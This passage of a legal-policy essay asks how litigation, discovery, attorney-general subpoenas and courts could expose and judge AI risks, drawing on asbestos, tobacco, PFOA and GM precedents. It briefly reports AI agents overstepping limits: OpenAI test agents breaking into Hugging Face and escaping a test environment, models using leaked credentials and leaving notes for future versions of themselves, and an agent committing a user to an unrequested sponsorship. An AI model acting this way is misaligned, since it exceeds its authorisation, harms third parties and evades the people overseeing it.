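In 1935 the president of the asbestos company Raybestos-Manhattan wrote to a lawyer at its competitor Johns-Manville that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". The lawyer agreed that asbestosis should get as little publicity as possible. Workers' lawyers obtained these letters in 1977, about eight years after Clarence Borel sued, and Borel's family had already won without them. The letters mattered more for punitive damages, because they were evidence that the companies had deliberately kept quiet. Juries began awarding such damages against Johns-Manville in 1981, and the company filed for bankruptcy the next year. The letters did little to speed up OSHA, which did not make a lasting cut to its asbestos limit until 1986.

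The largest release of tobacco documents came from a case that Minnesota's attorney general and a private health insurer, Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota, filed together in August 1994. The companies handed over more than 30 million pages but fought to withhold about 39,000 documents under attorney-client privilege. The judge ruled that they could not use the privilege to cover up fraud, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene in April 1998. The settlement that May opened the document stores to the public, three years and nine months after the filing. The Justice Department used the documents in the fraud case it brought sixteen months later.

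The case over PFOA, a chemical that DuPont used to make Teflon, was faster. Wilbur Tennant, a West Virginia farmer, sued DuPont in 1999 because his cattle were dying downstream of a company landfill. His lawyer, Rob Bilott, came across a mention of PFOA and asked for everything DuPont had on it, which took a court order to get. The company produced about 110,000 pages, which showed that DuPont had found PFOA in local drinking water in 1984 and told neither the residents nor the authorities. In March 2001, less than two years after the suit began, Bilott sent the EPA and other agencies a letter of almost a thousand pages. A judge refused DuPont's request for an order to silence him.

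The EPA already had a law that required DuPont to report such information. In 2004 it accused the company of breaking that law, and in 2005 it collected $16.5 million. In 2006 it persuaded eight companies to agree to phase out PFOA by 2015. Evidence from discovery could alert the agency to the danger but couldn't make it write a rule quickly, and the EPA set no enforceable national limit for PFOA in drinking water until April 2024, 23 years after Bilott's letter.

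The General Motors ignition switch case is the best evidence that plaintiffs can find what a regulator has missed. Brooke Melton died in Georgia in March 2010 when her Chevrolet Cobalt lost power and crashed. The car's ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which shut off the engine and disabled the airbags. Staff at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had considered investigating airbag failures in these cars in 2007 and 2010 but had decided against it both times.

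Melton's parents sued in June 2011. Their engineer, Mark Hood, compared the switch from her car with a new replacement and found that GM had changed the part without changing its number. That explained why newer cars seemed safe and the pattern had been hard to spot. In April 2013 the family's lawyer showed the evidence to the GM engineer responsible for the switch, who denied knowing of any change. GM settled that September on confidential terms and began its recall in February 2014, 32 months after the suit was filed. NHTSA fined it $35 million three months later. GM's compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

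The Melton lawsuit made the facts undeniable inside GM. The company could have ordered a recall before the case ended, but it took ten months after the deposition to announce one. The public learned of the defect from the recall, which federal law requires a manufacturer to report, rather than from the court file.

All these cases are famous because discovery found something, so they don't show how often it finds nothing.

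### The records from *Musk v. OpenAI*

The most revealing documents so far about a frontier developer come from a dispute between its founders. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) reports that Musk first sued in February 2024, alleging that OpenAI had abandoned the nonprofit mission he had funded. In January 2026, 23 months later, the court unsealed thousands of pages, including parts of depositions by Sam Altman and most of the other people involved in his brief removal as chief executive in November 2023.

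Some of the material that lawsuits bring to light is what companies and their executives try hardest to keep private. Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in the federal social media cases, let Musk's claims go to trial partly because of a private note by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman wrote in 2017 that a commitment to remain a nonprofit would be "a lie" if the company changed its structure three months later (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, 2026). He later testified that he had never meant his journal to be public and that its use had been "very painful" (Wang, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026).

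Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified on 1 October 2025. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* shows that his lawyers marked the session highly confidential from the start, but much of the transcript is now online. Sutskever had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", in a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He had written a similar memo about Brockman, and his lawyers had kept a copy. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025) reports that a magistrate judge ordered him to produce it. Judge Gonzalez Rogers upheld the order two weeks later, according to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must produce 'Brockman memo,' in US discovery win for Musk* (2025).

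The most important testimony for safety concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. Sutskever's memo accused Altman of lying about whether the model had to go through the internal board that reviewed models before release. Under questioning, Sutskever admitted that he had heard this from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and did not know whether the board had reviewed the model. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Murati's own deposition is better evidence. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she testified that Altman wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the board. The *Wall Street Journal* had published a version of the story in March 2025, so the lawsuit mainly turned a press report into sworn testimony.

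Rosie Campbell, a former employee, also told the jury that OpenAI had dissolved two teams working on the risks of very advanced AI. A former director, Tasha McCauley, testified that the board had doubted whether it could trust what Altman told it. Piedmont Exedra reports that an expert on nonprofits said a board could not accept a release that evaded safety review, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming that Musk's lawyers could prove their version of events.

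The jurors never had to decide whether that version was true. In May 2026 they took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, DW reports. The testimony remained public, but its value for safety was partly accidental, because Musk was trying to prove that OpenAI had betrayed a charity. Before the evidence began, Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". In such a dispute, a document about a dangerous model comes out only if it helps someone argue about something else. The attorneys general who sued OpenAI later in 2026 relied mainly on harm to ChatGPT's users and on the Hugging Face break-in, so there is little sign that these records prompted their lawsuits.

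### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

Unlike asbestos manufacturers, AI companies also have a record of nearly every use of their product. Newspapers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, starting with the *New York Times* in December 2023, asked for these records to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise delete, including ones that users had deleted. That duty lasted until September. In November she ordered the company to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order on 5 January 2026, just over two years after the *Times* sued.

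OpenAI objected that almost all the conversations had nothing to do with newspapers and that its users had a right to privacy. The judges found that removing names and issuing a protective order was enough protection. But people sometimes identify themselves in the text of a conversation, and the users had no say in the case.

A sample of this size could reveal how often a safety failure occurs, which a few tragic cases cannot. Suppose ChatGPT encourages self-harm in one conversation in 100,000. A random sample of 20 million would contain about 200 examples, enough to estimate the rate to within about 14 per cent. The families suing over suicides could use such figures to show that a failure was common, or OpenAI could use them to show that it was rare. The newspapers' lawyers can't provide these figures because the protective order limits how they use the records. If they found a dangerous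 pattern while looking for copied articles, they might not be free to tell anyone.

### More than 80 incidents, 27 of them public

Legal process has extracted an important number from OpenAI, its count of more than 80 losses of control, which the California Attorney General's Office included in its complaint over the Hugging Face break-in. According to Xinhua's report on the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Some of the more than 50 others may have been trivial, and OpenAI and the state may count incidents differently, but outsiders can't judge that without descriptions of them.

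This number came from an investigation in which the attorney general could demand answers before suing anyone, not from private discovery. California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes an inquiry into incidents arising from OpenAI's operations and models, a scope that could extend well beyond Hugging Face. The state published the figure 47 days after it served the subpoena. LASST sued a day before the subpoena, but to get the same answer it would first have to survive a motion to dismiss, and a protective order might still keep that answer secret.

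Other states had asked similar questions earlier, but only by letter. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) is dated 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. It requests everything on previous intrusions by OpenAI's agents, including records of models using login details exposed online and of models leaving notes for future versions of themselves. These requests resemble a plaintiff's document requests, but there is no judge to enforce them.

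The subpoena had limits too. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and of refusing to describe all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it worked constructively with the state. If the complaint is right, the state learned how many times OpenAI had lost control but very little about what happened each time. Now that the state has sued, it can ask for the rest in discovery, and a judge can settle disputes. In the Minnesota tobacco case, a public official also used the tools of a lawsuit on the public's behalf.

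### What each tool reaches

| | When it can start | What it covers | Who learns the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private discovery | After a suit, often after a motion to dismiss | One dispute, in great depth | The parties; the public only if the material is unsealed |
| Attorney general's subpoena | Once an official has reason to investigate | Possible violations across the company | The state, which may publish it in a complaint |
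| Incident-report law | Within days of an incident | Every incident that fits the definition, at every covered company | Officials, sometimes the public |
| Audit or inspection | Before anyone is hurt | Whatever access the law or contract provides | The auditor, and often a regulator |

Incident reports are much faster than discovery, but they depend on the company to recognise an incident and report it honestly. DuPont failed to report what it knew about PFOA for almost two decades. GM did send NHTSA crash reports under a 2000 law, but the Transportation Department's inspector general found in a 2015 audit that GM had miscategorised some of them and that NHTSA staff had mishandled the data. In both cases, plaintiffs' lawyers with one client and years to work uncovered what the reporting system had missed. A developer that might have to produce its files in court has more reason to report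 accurately.

Unlike discovery, an audit can find a fault before it hurts anyone. An inspector who had examined OpenAI's test environment in June 2026 might have seen that agents could escape from it, while a plaintiff had nothing to sue over until July. But an audit depends on the auditors' access and skill, and an auditor who visits for a week will rarely read as many emails as a trial lawyer.

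### Secret settlements

The strongest objection to relying on discovery is that courts let the parties keep the evidence secret. In 2019 Reuters examined 115 of the largest federal product-liability litigations of the previous twenty years and found that judges had sealed evidence about public health or safety in about half of them, usually without explaining why. The victims' lawyers may keep quiet too, since their duty is to their client. By 1996 several of them had noticed a pattern of failures in Firestone tyres on Ford vehicles. They did not tell NHTSA because they feared that a weak investigation would clear the tyres and damage their cases, and about 190 people died in crashes linked to the tyres over the next four years.

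Public officials have also agreed to secrecy. When Kentucky settled with Purdue over OxyContin in 2015, the state attorney general's office agreed to destroy millions of pages of the company's documents. A deposition of Richard Sackler, a member of the family that owned Purdue, remained in the court file, and the news site STAT spent more than three years trying to get it released.

The first families to sue Character.AI settled before trial on undisclosed terms. Even a co-defendant may not get to see a settlement's terms. Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reports that a Texas federal court refused to show OpenAI the agreement between Apple and Musk's SpaceXAI, though OpenAI was still fighting the same lawsuit. The court found the terms irrelevant to the remaining claims.

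Defenders of confidentiality reply that sealing is rare and that secrecy helps cases settle. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, found in 2004 that fewer than one in 200 federal civil cases had a sealed settlement agreement. But that figure leaves out most settlements, because most settling parties never file their agreement with the court. A better reply is that legislatures and judges can limit the secrecy. Since 1990, Florida has barred its courts from issuing orders that conceal a public hazard. A judge can also write a protective order that lets lawyers send evidence of danger to a regulator, as Bilott did, while keeping it from competitors.

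### Trade secrets and dangerous details

AI companies have some good reasons for confidentiality. A document that explains how a model helped a tester design a pathogen, or how an agent broke out of a test environment, could help someone do the same. AI companies also frequently sue their competitors, and discovery could reveal each side's methods to the other.

Courts have handled comparable secrets for decades. They can restrict a document to outside lawyers and experts, or require them to read it on the company's premises. In the copyright cases, OpenAI let authors' representatives inspect its training data on a secured computer without an internet connection. These precautions protect the secret well enough, but they make discovery much less useful to the public. One compromise is to disclose that a failure occurred and how serious it was, which doesn't help a hacker, while withholding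 the method.

### The fear of writing things down

An engineer who expects a hostile lawyer to read an email may not send it. The best evidence of this comes from GM. In a 2008 presentation, the company told staff to avoid dozens of words in their reports, including "defect" and "safety". An internal inquiry after the recall found that some employees had taken no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any, but it could not establish that a lawyer had told them not to. Google set many employees' chats to delete automatically after a day, and a federal judge found in 2023 that it had failed to preserve relevant ones for a lawsuit. In 2025 current and former Meta researchers told Congress that lawyers had discouraged them from studying harm to children in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research.

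This is a serious problem for AI safety, because a developer's own staff are often the first to see a dangerous behaviour. If they discuss it only aloud, colleagues who join later won't know about it. *Musk v. OpenAI* may have made the problem worse by showing employees of AI companies that private messages and journals can be read out in court. Still, Sutskever wrote 52 pages with screenshots even though he worried they would get out.

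The law can encourage companies to record safety problems and keep those records. If a judge finds that a company deliberately destroyed electronic evidence to keep it from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavorable to the company. Legislatures can require a written record of every safety test and protect employees who raise concerns. They can also bar the use of some candid reviews in damages suits, as American law does for National Transportation Safety Board accident reports and many hospital reviews. This protection needs narrow limits, because a company could otherwise hide any embarrassing document by making it part of a "safety review".

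Some evidence also suggests that openness costs companies less than they fear. In the early 2000s, the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation. A study published in 2010 found that new claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may not explain the whole drop, but the surge in lawsuits that hospital lawyers had predicted did not occur.

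## How well courts judge technical risk

Once plaintiffs in an American lawsuit have a company's files, a judge trained in law usually decides what the files show about the danger, often with jurors who have no training in the subject. Critics say that judges and juries lack expertise, look at a risk only after it has caused harm, and see unusual cases, and that different courts reach different answers. Some of these criticisms have stronger evidence than others.

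### Four complaints about judges and juries

Many judges do not understand the science. Sophia Gatowski and colleagues reported in 2001 that, of 400 state judges they surveyed, only about 6 per cent could clearly explain falsifiability, the principle that a scientific claim must be open to disproof, and 4 per cent could explain an error rate. Taking cases away from juries might change little, though. In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges how they would have decided some 4,000 civil cases, and the judges agreed with the jury on liability 78 per cent of the time, although this does not show that either was right. Judges and juries also both rely on experts whom the two sides choose and pay, which helps the richer side. According to Kessler, the economist Andrei Shleifer argues that this advantage can bias the standard of care itself.

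The evidence for hindsight bias is stronger. In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski ran an experiment about a city that could have paid for a precaution against flooding. Of the people who saw only what the city knew beforehand, 24 per cent thought it should have paid, while 57 per cent of those who also learned that a flood had followed called the city negligent. A warning about hindsight made no significant difference.

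A jury in a chatbot case faces the same difficulty, because it reads one transcript and already knows the outcome. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. OpenAI can use this figure to argue that it could not tell who would die, while families can use it to argue that the danger was common and well known.

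Lawsuits can also produce bad rules even when nobody in court makes a mistake. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2010) point out in *The Trouble with Cases* that a ruling on one dispute sets policy for many others, and that the disputes that reach court tend to be abnormal. Judges have no research staff to find out what ordinary cases look like, and they can easily mistake the vivid facts in front of them for typical ones. For example, a court order requiring chatbots to end any conversation that mentions suicide might have protected Adam Raine, but it could also cut off users whom a careful reply would have steered towards help. Schauer and Zeckhauser add that legislators make the same error when they respond to a notorious case. California's chatbot law similarly followed a notorious case, the death of Sewell Setzer.

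Conflicting rulings do the most damage when the result depends on where a plaintiff sues. White found that an asbestos claim tried in Mississippi, West Virginia or Houston was worth about $3 million more than one tried elsewhere. A manufacturer learns little about safety from that difference. Other conflicts matter less, such as one that Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled in 2023 that some features of social media apps could count as products, while Judge Kuhl ruled that the platforms were not products under California law. Kuhl still let the negligence claims proceed, and one plaintiff, Kaley, won her case on them.

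### Errors in both directions

More than 30 million women worldwide took Bendectin, Richardson-Merrell's morning-sickness drug, after 1956. About 3 per cent of all babies have a birth defect, so some 900,000 of these women would have had an affected child even if the drug was harmless. Families began suing in 1977, alleging that Bendectin caused birth defects, and eventually brought about 2,000 claims. In 1983 the maker stopped selling the drug, which reportedly cost $10 million a year to insure and brought in $20 million. Some juries found for the families, but judges overturned all of those verdicts. The rate of birth defects did not fall after the drug disappeared. The FDA had never withdrawn its approval, but American women had no approved morning-sickness drug on the market for thirty years, until the agency approved the same combination of ingredients under a new name in 2013.

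The litigation over silicone breast implants cost far more. In December 1991 a jury awarded $7.3 million to a woman who blamed her implants for her connective-tissue disease. The FDA restricted implants in 1992 because the makers had not proved them safe, and lawsuits multiplied. Manufacturers agreed in 1994 to a settlement of about $4.2 billion, for which more than 400,000 women registered. That June, researchers at the Mayo Clinic reported that 749 women with implants had no more connective-tissue disease than similar women without them. The settlement collapsed, and Dow Corning, the largest maker, went bankrupt in 1995. The Institute of Medicine, an independent scientific body, reviewed the evidence in 1999 and also found no link to these diseases. The FDA let silicone implants back on the general market in 2006.

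Implants did cause other injuries. They could rupture or harden, and doctors later linked textured implants to a rare lymphoma. But the big awards were mostly for diseases that the implants probably had not caused.

In asbestos cases, courts at first denied payment to people who were dying and later paid many who were not ill. White cites estimates that between two-thirds and nine-tenths of claimants had no impairment. Plaintiffs' lawyers screened workers with X-rays and sued for anyone with scarring or thickening in the chest, which met the legal definition of an injury in many states. In 2004 the radiologist Joseph Gitlin and colleagues had independent readers examine 492 X-rays from asbestos claims. The plaintiffs' readers had found abnormalities in 96 per cent of the X-rays, while the independent readers found them in fewer than 5 per cent.

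Mass trials made such claims hard for defendants to resist. In one Mississippi case, White reports, 12 plaintiffs chosen from a group of 1,738 won $48 million, and some received $2 million or more without any detectable disease. The judge then threatened to let the same jury consider punitive damages for everyone else, and the defendants settled. This also hurt people with cancer, who were competing for the same limited money. New claims on the trust that compensates people harmed by Johns-Manville's asbestos rose from about 20,000 a year in the early 1990s to 91,000 in 2001, and that year the trust cut its payments to 5 per cent of a claim's value.

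### Screening experts and appointing neutral ones

Lawsuits over Bendectin also led to the main American safeguard against bad science in court. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, the maker's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies of over 130,000 patients, none of which showed that the drug caused birth defects. The families' eight experts relied on animal tests, the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of published data. The Supreme Court ruled in 1993 that a judge must check whether an expert's method is reliable before a jury hears the testimony. The judge can ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, and whether the field accepts it.

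The case then went back to an appeals court, which rejected the families' evidence in 1995. The court required proof that Bendectin had more than doubled the risk of a birth defect. A smaller increase would have left every family below the 50 per cent threshold, like the cancer patients in Dewees's pollution example.

Judges became stricter after *Daubert*. In surveys by the Federal Judicial Center, 75 per cent of federal judges in 1991 said they had let every expert testify without limits in their most recent civil trial, compared with 59 per cent in 1998. It is less clear that their decisions improved. Edward Cheng and Albert Yoon found in 2005 that it made no detectable difference whether a state used *Daubert* or the older test, which was based only on general acceptance. Strict screening also mainly hurts plaintiffs, because they have to prove their case. In an AI case they may have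 no published studies to offer, because the developer holds the data.

Federal judges can appoint neutral experts, but in the early 1990s four in five told the Federal Judicial Center that they had never done so. In the silicone breast implant litigation, Judge Sam Pointer appointed a panel of four scientists in 1996, at a cost of about $800,000. They reported in late 1998 that the evidence did not show that implants caused connective-tissue or immune disease. The panel was probably right, but it reported more than three years after the implant maker Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy.

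Neutral scientists can help plaintiffs as well. DuPont's 2005 settlement with people who had drunk water contaminated with PFOA set up a panel of three epidemiologists, who used data on about 69,000 people. By 2012 they had found probable links to six diseases, including kidney cancer, and DuPont could no longer dispute that PFOA could cause them. DuPont lost three trials, and in 2017 it and its successor company paid $671 million to settle about 3,550 claims. This is perhaps the best example of a court process getting a hard scientific question right, though the panel took seven years.

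When courts handle many similar lawsuits together, one ruling on expert testimony can decide thousands of cases. In December 2022 a federal judge in Florida excluded the experts who linked the heartburn drug Zantac to cancer, which ended the federal litigation. Her ruling did not bind state courts. A Delaware judge let similar experts testify in about 75,000 cases in 2024, and the drug company GSK agreed to pay up to $2.2 billion that October. In July 2025 Delaware's supreme court ruled that the judge had applied too weak a test. White notes that asbestos lawyers moved to state courts because federal cases slowed down once they all went to one judge.

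### What a court must decide about an AI system

If a court decides that an AI system is a product, a victim can sue under product liability as well as negligence. Ramakrishnan wrote in 2026 that no state court had clearly settled whether software is a product, although a Missouri appeals court had treated the Lyft app as one in 2025. Even if courts decide that it is, product liability covers only what a company sells or distributes. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face and had not sold or distributed them, so a victim of that attack would probably have to rely on negligence.

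In a negligence case, the court must decide what reasonable care required, and AI developers have few settled customs to measure a defendant against. Judges have set a standard without a settled custom before. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried radios, but the court said that a whole industry might be careless. A jury in an AI case could consider what tests the developer ran, what its competitors did and what it promised in its own safety framework.

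A court wouldn't have to understand how the model works inside. Ramakrishnan compares this with cases of human error, which courts decide without explaining how the brain works. The court can look at a company's policies, its decision to release the model and the rate of accidents. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions. In its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, for example, OpenAI says that GPT-4o passed thorough tests, including tests on users' mental health.

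To prove a design defect, plaintiffs in many states must show that a safer design was practical. The Raines have a good argument here because, they allege, OpenAI already cut off requests for copyrighted material. An expert could also run an experiment that is impossible with a pill or a car crash, by putting the stored conversation through the model as released and then with the missing safeguard added. Replies vary at random, so the expert would repeat this many times. If 30 in 1,000 replies encouraged self-harm without the safeguard and three in 1,000 did with it, the missing safeguard accounted for nine in ten of the harmful replies. The company would need to have kept the old model, and it could object that different early replies would have changed what the user wrote later.

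### Causation in a suicide and a cyberattack

Suppose a depressed 16-year-old talks to a chatbot for months, it encourages him to harm himself, and he dies by suicide. His parents sue, saying the developer tested the chatbot too little. They have to prove that the chatbot contributed to his death and that better testing would have prevented the harmful replies. Weil has argued that models are too opaque for plaintiffs to prove the second point. The rerun experiment might help if the parents can show that proper testing would have led the company to add the safeguard.

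They must also prove that the replies affected their son. The company will say that he was already ill, as OpenAI does in the Raine case. Coincidence is a serious problem, as it was with Bendectin. At the worldwide rate of about nine suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 72,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. But a transcript can show a boy changing his plans after a reply, while there was no such record of what Bendectin did in a particular pregnancy. The transcript is much better evidence than the fact that he used the product, though it cannot show what he would have done without it.

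Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which relieves others of responsibility, with exceptions for those that had a duty to prevent it, such as hospitals and prisons. The parents' case is stronger if the company's system had flagged their son as at risk.

Courts often make it easier to prove causation when the defendant was clearly careless. If a company failed to give a warning, many courts presume that the victim would have followed one. In a 1998 drug overdose case, Judge Guido Calabresi wrote that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan expects AI plaintiffs to benefit from this approach.

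If a criminal uses a model to carry out a cyberattack, the victim must first show which model it was. A developer that runs the model on its own computers may have logs, but if it published the model for anyone to download, there may be no record. Ramakrishnan sees this as a perverse incentive, because the riskier kind of release is harder to trace.

The victim must then show that the attack would have failed without the model's help. Suppose novices succeed in one attack in ten alone and in four in ten with the model. Three in four of their successful attacks with the model then depend on its help, so the victim should win on this point. If a skilled group succeeds six times in ten alone and eight times in ten with the model, only one in four of its successes with the model depends on that help. The skilled group's victim would lose, even though the model made the attack considerably more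 likely. Liability may therefore give developers a stronger reason to stop models from helping novices than from helping skilled attackers.

An attacker's crime does not necessarily excuse the developer. Florida's supreme court held in 2008 that a laboratory handling anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it to kill. The suits over the shooting at Florida State University test how far such reasoning extends to chatbots. In August 2026, a survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). In another of the cases, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The company has also invoked the First Amendment, but a victim's widow argues that free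 speech does not shield it from the suit (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

In cases involving AI agents, the court may have to divide responsibility between the developer and an innocent user. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. Overnight, the agent committed him to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao proposes that courts use the log of the interaction to find where the agent went beyond the task the user had authorised. A jury can make that judgment without technical training.

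### Agencies have experts, but judges review their work

An agency can hire specialists, collect data on a whole industry and study ordinary cases as well as tragic ones. The FDA was right about Bendectin when some juries were wrong. But regulators also make mistakes by being too lax or too strict. OSHA kept an inadequate asbestos limit under pressure from industry, and the FDA restricted silicone implants for seven years after the Institute of Medicine's review. Agencies may also lack staff. Auditors found in 2015 that one person at the car-safety agency NHTSA did the first reading of every driver complaint, about 330 a day.

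Generalist judges often have the last word on an agency's rules, as they did when they overturned the 1989 asbestos ban. Their power grew in June 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* that judges must decide for themselves what an unclear statute means. Until then, under the forty-year-old *Chevron* doctrine, federal judges had accepted an agency's reading if it was reasonable. In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan gave as an example the question of when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein", which she thought the FDA could judge better than a court. The day before *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court had issued an air-pollution opinion that several times confused nitrogen oxides, which form smog, with nitrous oxide, or laughing gas. It later corrected the text.

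After *Loper Bright*, judges still generally accept an agency's findings of fact if the evidence supports them, and Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion. But the ruling could have a large effect. In appeals court rulings from 2003 to 2013, Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker found that agencies won about 77 per cent of the time when judges applied *Chevron* and 39 per cent when they gave no deference. Part of that gap probably arose because judges applied *Chevron* in cases where the agency already had a stronger case. A new federal AI agency would face this stricter review from the start, unless Congress defined its powers very clearly.

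### Should courts set the standard for AI?

Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main basis for AI liability. It applies to every use of a model, including internal ones, and lets a court weigh the benefits of a release as well as its risks. He wants judges to expand negligence by letting a case reach a jury solely because a model behaved in an obviously unacceptable way, such as urging a child to kill himself. He also wants them to hold that developers owe a duty of care in some cases of financial or emotional harm where negligence law now offers no remedy. He admits that the fear of lawsuits can discourage a company from testing its models, which would leave courts with less evidence.

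Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, favors strict liability, which would leave courts with less to judge. A jury would not have to decide which precautions were reasonable. The developer would have a financial reason to use its own expertise to find the best ones, even if experts and politicians disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hindsight would also matter less, because nobody would have to judge whether the company should have foreseen the accident. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill under which the test is whether the AI's conduct would have been wrongful if a human had done it, which is a judgment jurors are used to making.

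Strict liability is a good answer to the complaint that courts lack technical expertise, but courts must still decide causation, often the hardest question in these cases. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability could even make causation harder for plaintiffs to prove, since courts relax the proof they require partly because they have seen proof of carelessness.

In *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues that courts and states lack the knowledge, resources and consistency to set rules for AI. He fears that judges without technical training could shape the industry in ways nobody intended, and he wants Congress to stop the states from writing separate rules. Weil replied that the basic rules of negligence are similar in every state, and that strict liability does not require companies to follow fifty different sets of precautions.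 The asbestos verdicts suggest that similar rules can still produce very different results. But if Congress banned state rules without replacing them, even less expertise would be available to judge the risk.

In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Dean Ball distrusts courts for a different reason. Judges and scholars built modern American product liability largely without a vote, and Ball expects any limit on it to erode over time. He also objects to the "casino dynamics" in which a few lucky plaintiffs win large sums. One of his alternatives is a system of contracts, negotiated by AI, that would divide the risk between developers and their customers in return for protection from lawsuits. This might work for a business that uses an AI agent. It is a poor fit for bystanders such as a hacked company or a stalking victim, although Ball suggests the contracts could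 include compensation for them.

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of the law often guide courts, is trying to give judges more help. Its council approved a project on AI liability in October 2024, according to its *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* says the project covers only bodily injury and property damage. Ramakrishnan and Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, are writing principles because there were too few decided cases to summarise. A British group of legal experts has attempted something similar. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* reports that the group took comments on a draft until February 2026.

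The American Law Institute's *ALI Reporter* (2026) lists no AI text among those that members voted on in May 2026. Advisers to the American project met to discuss a draft on 26 June. Judges may have to try the first chatbot cases without an approved text, and even an approved text would not bind any court.

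## Harms too large to compensate

Even a court that answers every technical question correctly cannot make a defendant pay more money than it has. This limit rarely matters for ordinary injuries, because a large AI developer can pay for a wrongful death or a data breach. But if someone used its model to start a pandemic, or to carry out a cyberattack that shut down a country's power grid, the developer would be judgment-proof, because it would go bankrupt after paying for a small part of the damage.

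### When to rely on lawsuits

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine whether lawsuits or rules control a risk better. The first is who knows more about the risk. If the company does, liability works well, because the company chooses its own precautions and pays for its mistakes. The second is whether the company could pay for all the harm it might cause. The third is whether the victims would sue, since a company can ignore a harm that nobody will trace to it. The fourth is administrative cost. Shavell (2012) adds that negligence law is cheaper to enforce than regulation, because a court examines a company's conduct only after someone gets hurt, while an inspector also has to check companies that never hurt anyone.

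For frontier AI, some of these considerations favor lawsuits and others favor regulation. Developers know far more about their models than officials do, and investigating only the failures saves a lot of money. But victims may not sue, because, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, if a criminal uses a model to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. The largest harms would also exceed what any developer could pay.

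### A $30 million safeguard

A simple model shows how much these two weaknesses matter. It starts from the earlier formula for the total that society wants to minimise, the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x)·h

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, adds the chance q that victims sue and the company's assets A. A strictly liable company then minimises a different sum:

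x + p(x)·q·min(h, A)

The term min(h, A) is the smaller of the harm and the assets, since a company cannot pay more than it has.

Suppose a developer with $1 billion in assets is about to release a product that could cause $10 billion of harm. A $30 million safeguard would cut the chance of that harm from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. This would reduce the expected harm to society by half a per cent of $10 billion, or $50 million, so the safeguard is worth its cost. But it would reduce the company's expected losses by only half a per cent of $1 billion, or $5 million, and by less if the victims might not sue.

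| Expected cost, including the safeguard | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| To society | $100 million | $80 million |
| To the company, if victims are sure to sue | $10 million | $35 million |
| To the company, if there is an even chance that they sue | $5 million | $32.5 million |

The company would install the safeguard if it expected to pay at least $6 billion after an accident. If the victims are certain to sue, assets of $6 billion are enough to give the company this incentive, even though the harm is larger. If the chance of a suit is below 60 per cent, the company would not install the safeguard, however large its assets.

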